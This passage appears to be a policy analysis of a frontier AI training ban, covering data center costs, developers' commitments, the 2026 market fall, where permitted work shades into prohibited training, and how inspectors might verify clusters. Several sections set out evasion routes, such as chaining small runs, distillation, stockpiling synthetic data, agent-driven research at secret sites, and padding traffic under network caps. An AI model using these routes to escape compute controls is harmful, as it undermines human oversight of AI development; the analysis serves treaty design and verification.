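A gigawatt of servers is about 7,700 GB200 racks, or 550,000 chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a data center of this size costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. The paper's yearly total implies that about $24 billion of the construction cost goes to servers and networking, and the remaining $14 billion to the building, the power connection and other works.

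The capital recovery formula used earlier, cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ), gives the yearly payment for each part of the site. With r at 8 percent, that payment is 25 percent of the purchase price for chips that last five years and under 12 percent of the cost of a building that lasts 15 years.

| Item | Price | Life | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $24 billion | 5 years | $6.0 billion |
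| Building, power connection and other works | $14 billion | 15 years | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | | | $0.6 billion |
| Staff, repairs, taxes and water | | | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | | $8.5 billion |

Epoch AI assumes that the servers draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other equipment add 14 percent, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour. Doubling the electricity price would raise the yearly total by only 7 percent. The price of the chips matters far more. With Epoch AI's other hardware estimate, the $30 billion used earlier, the total would be $10 billion a year.

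For this gigawatt, the three standards for judging an offramp become:

- $0.9 billion a year to cover running costs, or about 19 cents per chip-hour;
- $8.5 billion to recover the outlay at 8 percent, or about $1.76 per chip-hour;
- $13.5 billion to earn 25 percent, or about $2.80 per chip-hour.

### What it could earn

Suppose a GB200 rack in practice generates a third of the earlier example's upper limit of 105,000 tokens a second. A gigawatt of these racks at full use could generate about 8.5 quadrillion tokens a year, so the owner would take in about $8.5 billion a year for every dollar received per million tokens.

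The owner receives only part of what the customer pays. If a developer charges $3 per million output tokens, the middle of the 2025 range, and keeps the 67 percent margin in Amodei's example, $1 is left for computing. (This ignores what customers pay for the text they send, which would add some revenue.)

| Owner receives per million tokens | Equivalent rent per chip-hour | Revenue with 50% of capacity sold | With 70% sold | With 90% sold |
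|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $0.44 | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.9 billion |
| $0.50 | $0.88 | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.8 billion |
| $1 | $1.75 | $4.2 billion | $5.9 billion | $7.6 billion |
| $2 | $3.50 | $8.5 billion | $11.9 billion | $15.3 billion |

Every combination covers the running costs. Only the $2 price recovers the outlay, and the owner has to sell most of the capacity at that price to earn 25 percent. At $1, even an owner who sells 90 percent of the capacity falls almost $1 billion a year short of the full cost.

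Rents in 2026 were much higher than any in the table. In June, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $5.30 per chip-hour. At that price, a gigawatt of capacity would earn about $25 billion a year and recover its whole construction cost in roughly 18 months. A broad ban would end the shortage behind that price, but an owner in SpaceX's position could still cover the full cost of a new cluster if rents fell by two-thirds.

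### Why a cluster that loses money stays on

An owner who receives $1 per million tokens and sells half the capacity earns $4.2 billion a year and spends $0.9 billion on running costs. The remaining $3.3 billion doesn't cover the annual capital cost of $7.6 billion, so the owner loses $4.3 billion a year. Switching the machines off would raise the loss to $7.6 billion, because the capital cost would still be due.

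The owner might sell instead. Five years of $3.3 billion a year, discounted at 8 percent, is worth about $13 billion, roughly a third of what the site cost to build.

Bankruptcies would therefore do little to reduce the supply of computing, because the machines would keep running under new owners. Those owners would have lower costs and could charge less than anyone still paying off the original price. In the worst case, rents could fall toward 19 cents an hour, the rent at which an owner would do better to turn the chips off.

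### The gap that exists without a ban

Many owners may fail to recover their costs even if nobody restricts training. The market research firm Gartner (2026) calculates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion to reach them, a gap of $4.9 trillion.

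Gartner forecasts that AI providers will spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Including 2025, the total is $7.5 trillion. Gartner does not expect owners to earn a 12 percent return before the end of 2032. If spending continues at its present pace, owners could have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of it by the end of 2030.

The $4.9 trillion figure probably overstates the problem. The required revenue is larger than all the spending, so Gartner appears to compare the full price of a chip bought in 2030 with only the income received by the end of that year, although the chip would keep generating income until about 2035.

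If owners instead pay for each data center over its working life, the gigawatt above costs $9.6 billion a year at a 12 percent return, or about a quarter of its purchase price. If yearly spending climbs from $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2030, owners need about $4.6 trillion through 2030. The gap shrinks to $1 trillion, which would still be enough to ruin many of the weaker companies.

The result also depends on what share of customers' money reaches the data centers. Hong reports that Gartner puts the ceiling at 30 percent of the revenue from AI software, services and consumer products. Anthropic spent about 48 percent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the June quarter of 2026. But Gartner's total includes companies that sell applications built on other companies' models, and these would spend a smaller share on computing.

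### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic has shown that a developer can pay for its research and still make an operating profit. At the end of 2025, its optimistic projection for the year was a loss before interest, taxes and depreciation of $5.2 billion, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to figures cited by Epoch AI. The company published a prospectus for selling its shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier.

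In the June quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, or 8 percent of revenue, after paying to train new models, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). The company reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the half-year, mostly from revaluing notes that investors can convert into shares. The revaluation used no cash, and Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

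Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in the June quarter, up from about 40 cents in early 2025. That figure seems to have fallen to about $1.70 in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives revenue of $16.8 billion for that quarter, and Epoch AI puts spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion.

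A ban could improve these accounts. Assuming the margins considered earlier, research took between 29 and 65 percent of Anthropic's computing budget in 2026. If the company had done no research in the June quarter and had kept its customers, it would have saved $1.6 billion to $3.6 billion and made an operating profit of $2.6 billion to $4.6 billion.

Companies might struggle to keep their customers without new models. Lorica reports that models Anthropic released in the six months before September accounted for more than 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue. The accounts can't show how many customers would have spent less if an older model had been the best available.

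OpenAI is further than Anthropic from covering its costs. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had about $5.7 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of around minus 122 percent, which is a loss of roughly $7 billion. The figures are unaudited, and the two companies may not use the same definitions.

Research and expansion probably explain most of OpenAI's loss. Sacra projects that OpenAI will spend $14.1 billion on inference in 2026, or about $3.5 billion a quarter if spread evenly. Subtracting that from first-quarter revenue leaves $2.2 billion for salaries, sales and everything else. Without research, OpenAI might come close to breaking even, but only if it could get out of paying for the rest of the $50 billion of computing that Epoch AI says it has committed to buy in 2026.

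### How much of the bill is fixed

Press totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different things. Tully gets $630 billion by adding up seven contracts that the prospectus lists as infrastructure service agreements and equipment leases. About 70 percent of that, or $441 billion, is take-or-pay. Lorica gets almost $800 billion by adding up estimates for individual deals, some of which are easier to cancel than others. Mowshowitz also gives roughly $800 billion.

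Anthropic's first rental from SpaceX shows that a headline total may far exceed what a company is bound to pay. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reached its $45 billion figure by counting all the payments through May 2029. But either company could leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing, as quoted by Willison (2026). On those terms, Anthropic was never bound to more than about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion.

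The take-or-pay figure is therefore the one to use in judging a ban. It equals about 11 years of Anthropic's computing bill at the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic had to pay it in equal parts over seven years, it would owe $63 billion a year, nearly as much as its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Tully reports that Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it raised more than $93 billion in November by selling shares to the public. Together these would pay a little under half of the fixed commitments. The rest has to come from customers, and many of the largest can cut their spending without waiting for a long contract to expire.

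### What the market fall of November 2026 measured

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, although no government had banned frontier training. Nvidia lost 47.5 percent of its value between October 6 and November 20, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq lost 17.9 percent, and the broader S&P 500 lost 11.6 percent.

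One explanation is that voters backed limits on new data centers in the midterm elections on November 3. Two days later the S&P 500 had its worst day since April 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the chipmaker AMD fell 17.3 percent that day and Nvidia 9.3 percent, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each lost between 2 and 4 percent. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the capacity the United States was due to add in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

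Limits on construction would hurt companies that sell chips and power equipment, but they should help anyone who already owns a data center, because existing capacity would become scarcer. The neocloud CoreWeave nevertheless fell 9.8 percent on the same day, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record. CoreWeave needs new sites to grow, which may explain part of the fall, but the record insurance cost suggests that investors were also worried about its loans. US interest rates had risen late in the summer, and by mid-November traders thought another rise in December was nearly certain, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026).

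Investors had also become less willing to reward spending. CFO Dive reports that Alphabet's shares fell about 7 percent earlier in the year after it raised its planned 2026 capital spending to between $195 billion and $205 billion. They fell even though its cloud revenue had just grown 82 percent and its finance chief said demand still exceeded capacity.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November over a personal scandal. Deutscher reports that the company's shares fell from $173.73 to as low as $125 while he was away and rose 30 percent on the day he returned. Investors evidently blamed his absence for much of that drop. But the shares had already lost more than a quarter of their peak value before he resigned.

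Thoelcke (2026), in *Is the AI Trade Broken, or Did Hedge Funds Just Get Squeezed?*, raises another possibility, that funds that bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall, whatever they think of the companies. That forced selling would make a fall deeper and faster without revealing much about what data centers will earn.

These explanations overlap, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The loss of confidence in financing and returns matters most for an offramp, because a training ban would hit companies whose lenders were already nervous. None of the explanations involves a training ban, so a ban would add to the existing damage.

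### What a ban would add

The idle time itself would cost fairly little. Each freed gigawatt would lose $5 billion to $8 billion before customers filled it, at most about a fifth of what it cost to build, under the assumptions behind the $40 billion to $80 billion temporary guarantee considered earlier.

Lower prices would cost far more, because they would reduce every machine's income, including those that had never done any training. If rents had just covered the full cost, at $1.76 per chip-hour, and a ban then halved them for five years, the owner of each gigawatt would lose about $4.3 billion a year. Discounted at 8 percent to the day the ban began, those losses would total $17 billion. The world's AI chips at the end of 2026 would draw about 35 gigawatts if they were all GB200s, so the worldwide loss would be close to $600 billion.

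That total is based on the assumptions that rents initially equal full cost and that every owner's rent falls at once. Owners who charge shortage prices could lose half their rent and still make money, and long contracts would protect some of the others for years.

A ban would also spare investors much of the spending that makes up Gartner's gap. By the end of 2026, AI providers will have spent about $1.5 trillion on infrastructure in two years. To earn 12 percent on it, owners would need about a quarter of the purchase price each year. That is about $380 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion from 2027 through 2030, which is less than half the revenue Gartner expects to reach data centers.

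Gartner's revenue forecast includes income from machines that nobody has built yet, and presumably from better models, so revenue would be lower under a freeze. But the owners of existing machines could receive about half of what Gartner predicts and still earn their 12 percent.

If Gartner's revenue forecast is right, a ban at the end of 2026 could save investors from larger losses later in the decade. But earlier forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic were far too low. If Gartner's is also too low, the canceled data centers would have been profitable, and a ban would cost investors money.

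The highest standard, matching what investors hoped for, is out of reach under a ban. Before the share sale, Tully reported that Anthropic was expected to be valued at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. At 25 times yearly profit, a generous price for a mature business, a $2 trillion valuation requires a profit of $80 billion a year. That is about 20 times Anthropic's annualized operating profit for the June quarter.

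Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a bet on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. On his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A ban on frontier training would outlaw that plan, but Anthropic could still sell existing models to the knowledge workers whose output, according to the prospectus, is worth more than $40 trillion a year. Lorica points out that model developers could collect only part of that value even without a ban.

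### Who would bear the loss

Adding up each company's exposure would count the same money more than once. The $441 billion that Anthropic must pay is future income for Amazon, Microsoft and its other suppliers, which can include it in their backlogs of signed orders. Software Strategies Blog gives Oracle's backlog as $664 billion and cites Citi's estimate of about $1.7 trillion for the large cloud companies in mid-2026. If a ban made some of these orders unprofitable, the two sides would have to settle who took the loss.

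Developers would be the first to bear the shortfall. A ban on training would not make it illegal to rent chips, so a developer would have trouble arguing that the law released it from a take-or-pay contract, unless the contract provided for a ban. Anthropic has enough cash to pay $63 billion a year for more than three years, even with no revenue from customers. OpenAI, which was losing about $7 billion a quarter in early 2026, would need to raise more money just as a ban removed the main reason to invest in it.

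Chips that a developer owns would also lose resale value. Anthropic has mostly rented its machines, and it spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026. According to Tully, it now plans to buy the chips for some data centers that other companies will operate. Anthropic, rather than a landlord, would bear the loss on those chips.

If a developer stopped paying, its cloud supplier would have to find new tenants at lower rents. Hong reports that Gartner considers Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet better protected because they have profits from other businesses. But they have less spare cash than they used to. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of those three companies, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. A ban would give them a reason to cancel new construction, which would let their cash recover.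 Oracle is probably the most exposed of the five, because it has a huge backlog and a smaller business to absorb losses.

Neoclouds have much less protection. Suppose one built the $38 billion, one-gigawatt site with $27 billion of loans and $11 billion from its shareholders. If its revenue fell to $4.2 billion a year, the site would be worth about $13 billion. The shareholders would lose their whole investment, and the lenders would recover about half their money. Neoclouds also tend to pay more to borrow. At 12 percent, a neocloud would have to charge about $2 per chip-hour to break even, compared with $1.76 for an owner that pays 8 percent.

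Many neoclouds may not survive even without a ban. Reuters reported on November 5 that shares in CoreWeave and a rival, Nebius, had fallen by half or more since October 6. Gartner expects more than 80 percent of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026). A ban would probably make those failures happen sooner and leave lenders with a larger share of the loss, because lenders would have to sell the machines while many other owners were also selling.

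Chipmakers have already been paid for the machines now in service, but they would lose most of their future sales. Nvidia's data center revenue was $89.0 billion in the quarter that ended in July. In November, Gartner forecast that spending on AI servers would rise from $528 billion in 2026 to $957 billion in 2027.

Under a ban, chipmakers might sell little more than replacements. The world will have about 48 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and replacing a fifth of them each year would take about 10 million, compared with the roughly 32 million installed in 2026. Even those orders would be slow to come, because most of the machines are less than two years old. Memory makers would suffer too, since Epoch AI estimates that memory accounts for 63 percent of the component cost of an AI chip. Micron has already sold 75 percent of what it can make in 2027, according to Deutscher, but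 many buyers would want to cancel.

Permitted work would replace some of the income that data center owners lost, but it would give chipmakers almost nothing, because every old machine reused for that work is one fewer new machine they can sell. Chipmakers would therefore have more reason than anyone else to oppose a ban, or to lobby for looser rules once it was in force.

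## Where does permitted work turn into prohibited training?

Chipmakers could seek looser rules without overturning a ban by arguing that some profitable activity isn't really training. Several activities are close enough to training to make that argument plausible.

Article II of the MIRI draft's earlier version defines a training run as any computation that adjusts a model's weights through learning or search, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as well as pretraining. Writing a better prompt does not count, because the weights stay the same. Developers must count either the operations they performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so they can't reduce their totals by switching to low-precision arithmetic.

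Any training of a model older than the treaty counts as post-training, whatever the method, so it falls under the 10²³ FLOP limit for old models instead of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit for new ones. Without this rule, an obvious workaround would be to take a model already trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and add another 10²⁴ as a "new" pretraining run. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov infers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures that both companies probably improve existing models by continuing their pretraining.

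### Fine-tuning, new knowledge and safety repairs

Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token. At six operations per weight per token, the limit of 10²³ FLOP allows about 170 billion training tokens. Some invented but plausible jobs compare with the limits as follows:

| Job | Training tokens | FLOP | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 hospital letters, three times over | 300 million | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | No report |
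| Safety repair with 10 million examples | 10 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | No report |
| Adding a year of news, laws and software manuals | 100 billion | 6 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Adding two years of the same material in one run | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | Prohibited |

Fine-tuning a model for a client fits easily within permitted work. A hospital, for example, gets a model that writes letters in the hospital's style, and the model learns little that would help anyone build a stronger one. The risk comes from many small runs on the same model. *Article II* doesn't define where one run ends and the next begins. Unless inspectors add up all the training a model has received since the treaty began, a developer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP with a little over a hundred unreported runs.

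Customers also want models with current knowledge. A programming agent that has never seen the latest version of a software library will write code that doesn't work. A developer can often avoid retraining by having the model look up documents as it works, which changes no weights. Retraining is riskier because a developer could include much better training material along with the new information. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in small experiments that improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 cut the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, while improvements in the models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

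Safety repairs use the same computation as fine-tuning. If users find a way to get weapon instructions from a model, the developer trains it on examples of refusing. But training that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it better at long tasks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop, later made chatbots useful enough to sell. The MIRI draft exempts safety evaluations, but a repair too large for the limits would need its own exception. Without one, the developer would have to withdraw the model.

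### Training that consists mostly of inference

An insurer might pay for reinforcement learning in which a model practices using the insurer's claims software. AI companies use the same method to improve their best models at programming and mathematics.

In reinforcement learning, most of the machine time can go to generating the model's practice attempts, which is inference, rather than to updating its weights. Generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, but chips are much less efficient at generating. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 percent of a chip's top speed and pretraining 15 to 35 percent. If generation runs at 5 percent and training at 30 percent, inference takes two-thirds of the machine time. If the developer also trains on only the best quarter of the attempts, that share rises to nearly nine-tenths.

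A treaty therefore has to specify whether the attempts count toward the total. *Article II* seems to include them, because it defines a run as a whole process and lists reinforcement learning and self-play among its examples. If they count, a developer that trained on a quarter of its attempts could make about 14 million of them, at 20,000 tokens each, before reaching the limit for an old model. If only the weight updates counted, it could make more than twice as many. Even 14 million attempts might be enough to teach a model a valuable new skill.

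Generating synthetic data, including training data, requires only inference. Some of this work is harmless, such as inventing patient records so that a hospital can test its software. But a developer could also have a model write and check millions of mathematics problems, then save them for a training run after the ban or at a secret site. Customers' conversations can be used the same way. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) classify computing by what it contributes to, so they propose counting both generating training data and serving customers whose conversations are later used for training as work on capabilities. In their example of a typical developer, the second category takes up 2 percent of all computing.

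Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Customers want the student because it costs less to run. Training a student with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²² FLOP. If the teacher used 100 billion weights per token, generating those tokens would take 2 × 10²³ FLOP, but that is inference and presumably wouldn't count toward the training limit. The student is a new model, so the higher ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would apply even if its teacher was older than the treaty.

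Distillation rarely produces a student model better than its teacher, but it helps weaker developers catch up. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. In a data center, those exchanges would have looked much like any other customer's work. A small student could also run on fewer than sixteen H100s, outside any monitored site.

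Reasoning for longer doesn't change a model's weights. A customer who wants a difficult proof or a search for software flaws can let a model reason for millions of tokens before it answers. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models stopped improving once they had used about as many tokens as on their longest training tasks. Some newer models keep improving well past that point, though perhaps only in fields like mathematics and hacking, where a model can easily tell whether it is making progress.

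If Tillman is right, a ban on training would not freeze the abilities of existing models. Halving the price of machine time would let each customer buy twice as much reasoning for the same money. That would help owners with idle chips, but it would also make dangerous tasks cheaper, and a limit on training would not prevent that.

### A DNA model and a weather model

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and Nvidia released in 2025, is a model trained to predict the next letter in DNA. Scientists use it to judge which mutations might cause disease and to design new sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters, which took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice the MIRI draft's ceiling, but a cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish the run in about six hours.

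Evo 2 would therefore need an exception, which either the United States or China could veto, possibly with good reason. The Institute for Progress points to research in which existing models designed working viral genomes, although Evo 2's developers left out of its training data viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Evo 2 can also handle sequences a million letters long, and a method for doing that might improve language models too.

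GraphCast, the weather model, is much smaller. Google DeepMind trained it for about four weeks on 32 of its own chips. If the chips ran at half their top speed, training would have taken about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, just above the level at which a developer needs approval. At 40 percent, it would have been just below. The same model might therefore either require the consent of two governments or require no paperwork, depending on how efficiently its developer used the chips.

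The MIRI draft would also restrict methods, allowing only approved techniques in this range. A weather center could retrain GraphCast on newer data fairly easily, but it might wait a long time for approval to try a new kind of model.

### AI agents that do AI research

A customer could rent a thousand agents for a month and ask them to find a training method that needs half as many operations. The agents would read papers, propose ideas, write code and analyze results, all of which is inference. The data center would earn as much as it would from any other software project. But the result would be a better algorithm, which anyone with chips could use to train a stronger model.

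The agents also need to test their ideas, and small tests would be legal under the FLOP limits. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which the MIRI draft would let anyone keep without registering them, could do a run of that size about every ten minutes.

Limits on training would slow research on algorithms even if nobody restricted the research itself. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, one design saves 10 percent of the computing in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Researchers who could do only small runs might discard that design.

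How much agents already speed up this research is uncertain. The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with AI assistance accounting for about 80 percent of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). But the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the method. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Epoch AI's own tests showed no recent acceleration as of August, according to the Institute for Progress.

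Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company with more productive researchers would also buy more computing for their experiments. He uses a formula in which L is research labor, human or AI, and C is research compute:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If a ban cut research compute by 90 percent and labor stayed the same, progress would fall to about 35 percent of its former rate. Developers could restore the old rate with 6.6 times as much labor, or about 43 times as much after a 99 percent cut. The formula probably overstates how well labor can replace compute at such extremes, since researchers who can't run experiments can't tell which of their ideas work. But a broad ban would also free millions of chips that could supply more labor by running AI agents, and the chips' owners would be looking for customers.

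Anthropic is experimenting with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks.

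A wait only helps while new models keep appearing. Under a freeze, every existing model would be more than 14 days old within two weeks, and agents could then do AI research without restriction. A permanent version would have to bar models above a certain level of ability from AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) considers such a rule, and distinguishes between applying it only inside AI companies and also applying it to customers. Under a training ban, the rule would have to cover customers, because otherwise a developer could move its research to an outside company that bought the same model.

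### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

The same amount of computing produces better models every year, so a fixed FLOP threshold weakens over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

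That is still about a hundred times the MIRI draft's ceiling. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *a* each year, then after ln(100) ÷ ln(*a*) years a training run at the ceiling can match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Scher and colleagues use a value of 3 for *a*, based on a study of models up to 2023. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 for models released from 2023 to 2025.

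| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until a 10²⁴ run matches a 10²⁶ model | Time until an unreported 10²² run does |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

These times are probably too short for a world with a ban, because the estimates come from years when companies could run large experiments. The highest estimates also measure how efficiently later models match earlier ones, and the later developers may have learned from the leaders' models. Patel and Han's two factors, multiplied together, imply a gain of only about 1.9-fold a year in very small runs. Even so, the MIRI draft is meant to last for decades if necessary, which is longer than any of these times.

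Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Even if regulators lowered the limits on a schedule, one discovery could undo several years of reductions.

Lowering the limits would also rule out some otherwise permitted work. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, the 10²³ limit for old models would have to fall to about 3 × 10²¹ after two years to stay equally strict. The safety repair in the earlier table would then exceed the limit.

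A limit on results would avoid this problem. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A company that reached the limit would have to stop, whether it got there with a clever algorithm or more chips. But developers measure this loss before reinforcement learning, so they could stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable.

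### Limits on research

To protect its FLOP limits, the MIRI draft also restricts research. Article VIII of the earlier version covers research on better methods of creating frontier models, methods for training across many sites or on consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. Officials would classify each kind of research as banned or as controlled, which means they would monitor it. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research.

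The article would cover even a new model design that only made answers cheaper, because it applies to gains in the efficiency of "deployment, or use" as well as in ability. Owners could therefore lose some of the price cuts that might bring in new customers. New prompting techniques would remain legal because they don't change the model's weights.

The restrictions apply to AI research whether people or agents do it. A provider that knowingly rented agents to someone doing banned work would be helping to break the treaty, even if it never trained a model. Scher and colleagues expect enforcement to be practical partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But if customers with little AI expertise can rent capable agents, many more people could do the research, and governments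 would need the controls on inference that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

Plan A relies on published algorithms instead. Publishing them stops one company from getting far ahead, but also gives any secret project the latest methods. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* concludes from Anthropic's figures that such projects would be easier than the plan's authors assumed, and that the plan's long pause could not last as long. Nesov is less worried because he guesses that the strongest models would still take at least 10²⁶ FLOP with the newest methods.

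Larsen and Dean's classification by purpose would support a looser rule. They suggest limiting research on capabilities to 15 percent of a company's computing, and roughly estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. They admit that such research is hard to define precisely. But data center owners would keep nearly all their present business, and developers could still sell new models.

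Roughly from strict to loose, the possible lines are:

| Line | Revenue it keeps | Risk it admits |
|---|---|---|
| No weight changes, and no AI research by agents | Other inference, simulation | Long reasoning gets more out of old models; developers stockpile training data |
| No weight changes | All inference, including agents for AI researchers; simulation | Agents find better algorithms for use after the ban or at a secret site |
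| Small training runs, with limits on research (MIRI draft) | Inference other than restricted research; fine-tuning, yearly updates, repairs, small scientific models | Chains of small runs, distillation, hidden research by agents |
| The same FLOP limits, without limits on research | All of the above, plus AI research and steadily cheaper small models | Permitted runs match today's 10²⁶-FLOP models, perhaps within one to four years |
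| A limit on capability (Plan A) | New models up to the limit | Tests underrate a model; published algorithms help secret projects |
| A 15 percent cap on capabilities research (Larsen and Dean) | Nearly all present business, including new frontier models | The frontier keeps advancing, with a delay of about a year |
| A 60-to-90-day wait before new models do AI research (Amodei) | All present business | Full automation of AI research arrives about two months later |

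## Can inspectors tell that a cluster does only permitted work?

The racks in a data center look the same whether they are running a model for customers or training a new one. To tell the difference, researchers have proposed limiting the data that moves between racks, wiping the machines' memory, repeating a random sample of the work, and measuring the power supply. Most of these proposals are still designs or small experiments. They also depend on guards, cameras and spot checks to make sure nobody has added a hidden cable or radio link.

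### Limits on the network

Racks exchange far more data when they train a model than when they serve customers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes grouping chips into fixed pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links out of it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart consider such limits relatively promising.

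A GB200 rack could serve as a pod. One network connects it to other racks at about 4 trillion bytes a second. Another network carries customers' requests and can handle perhaps a quarter as much, which is still plenty for training. Inspectors would therefore have to remove the first network and cap the second.

Suppose the racks are training a model with a trillion weights, and each update takes one byte per weight. Sending an update would take about a quarter of a second over the first network, but 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, at 10 megabytes a second.

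Text fits under that cap, but images don't, according to estimates in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. Lucid, which is developing this kind of equipment, recommends a cap of 125 megabytes a second:

| Traffic in or out of one rack | Amount | With a cap of 10 MB a second | With a cap of 125 MB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 1–2 MB a second | Fits | Fits |
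| Text prompts, with packaging | 5–6 MB a second | Fits | Fits |
| Prompts with many images | 30–60 MB a second | Too much | Fits |
| One training update | 1 trillion bytes | 28 hours | 2.2 hours |

Even text could exceed the tighter cap once it is formatted. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that chatbots often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. The rack in the earlier example writes 105,000 tokens a second, so its formatted output would come to 21 megabytes a second. The operator would have to add the formatting outside the rack to stay under the cap.

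Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times more chip time under its cap than it would without the cap. A cap ten times looser would reduce that multiple to 35. The estimate comes from an analysis that the company generated with Claude, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it.

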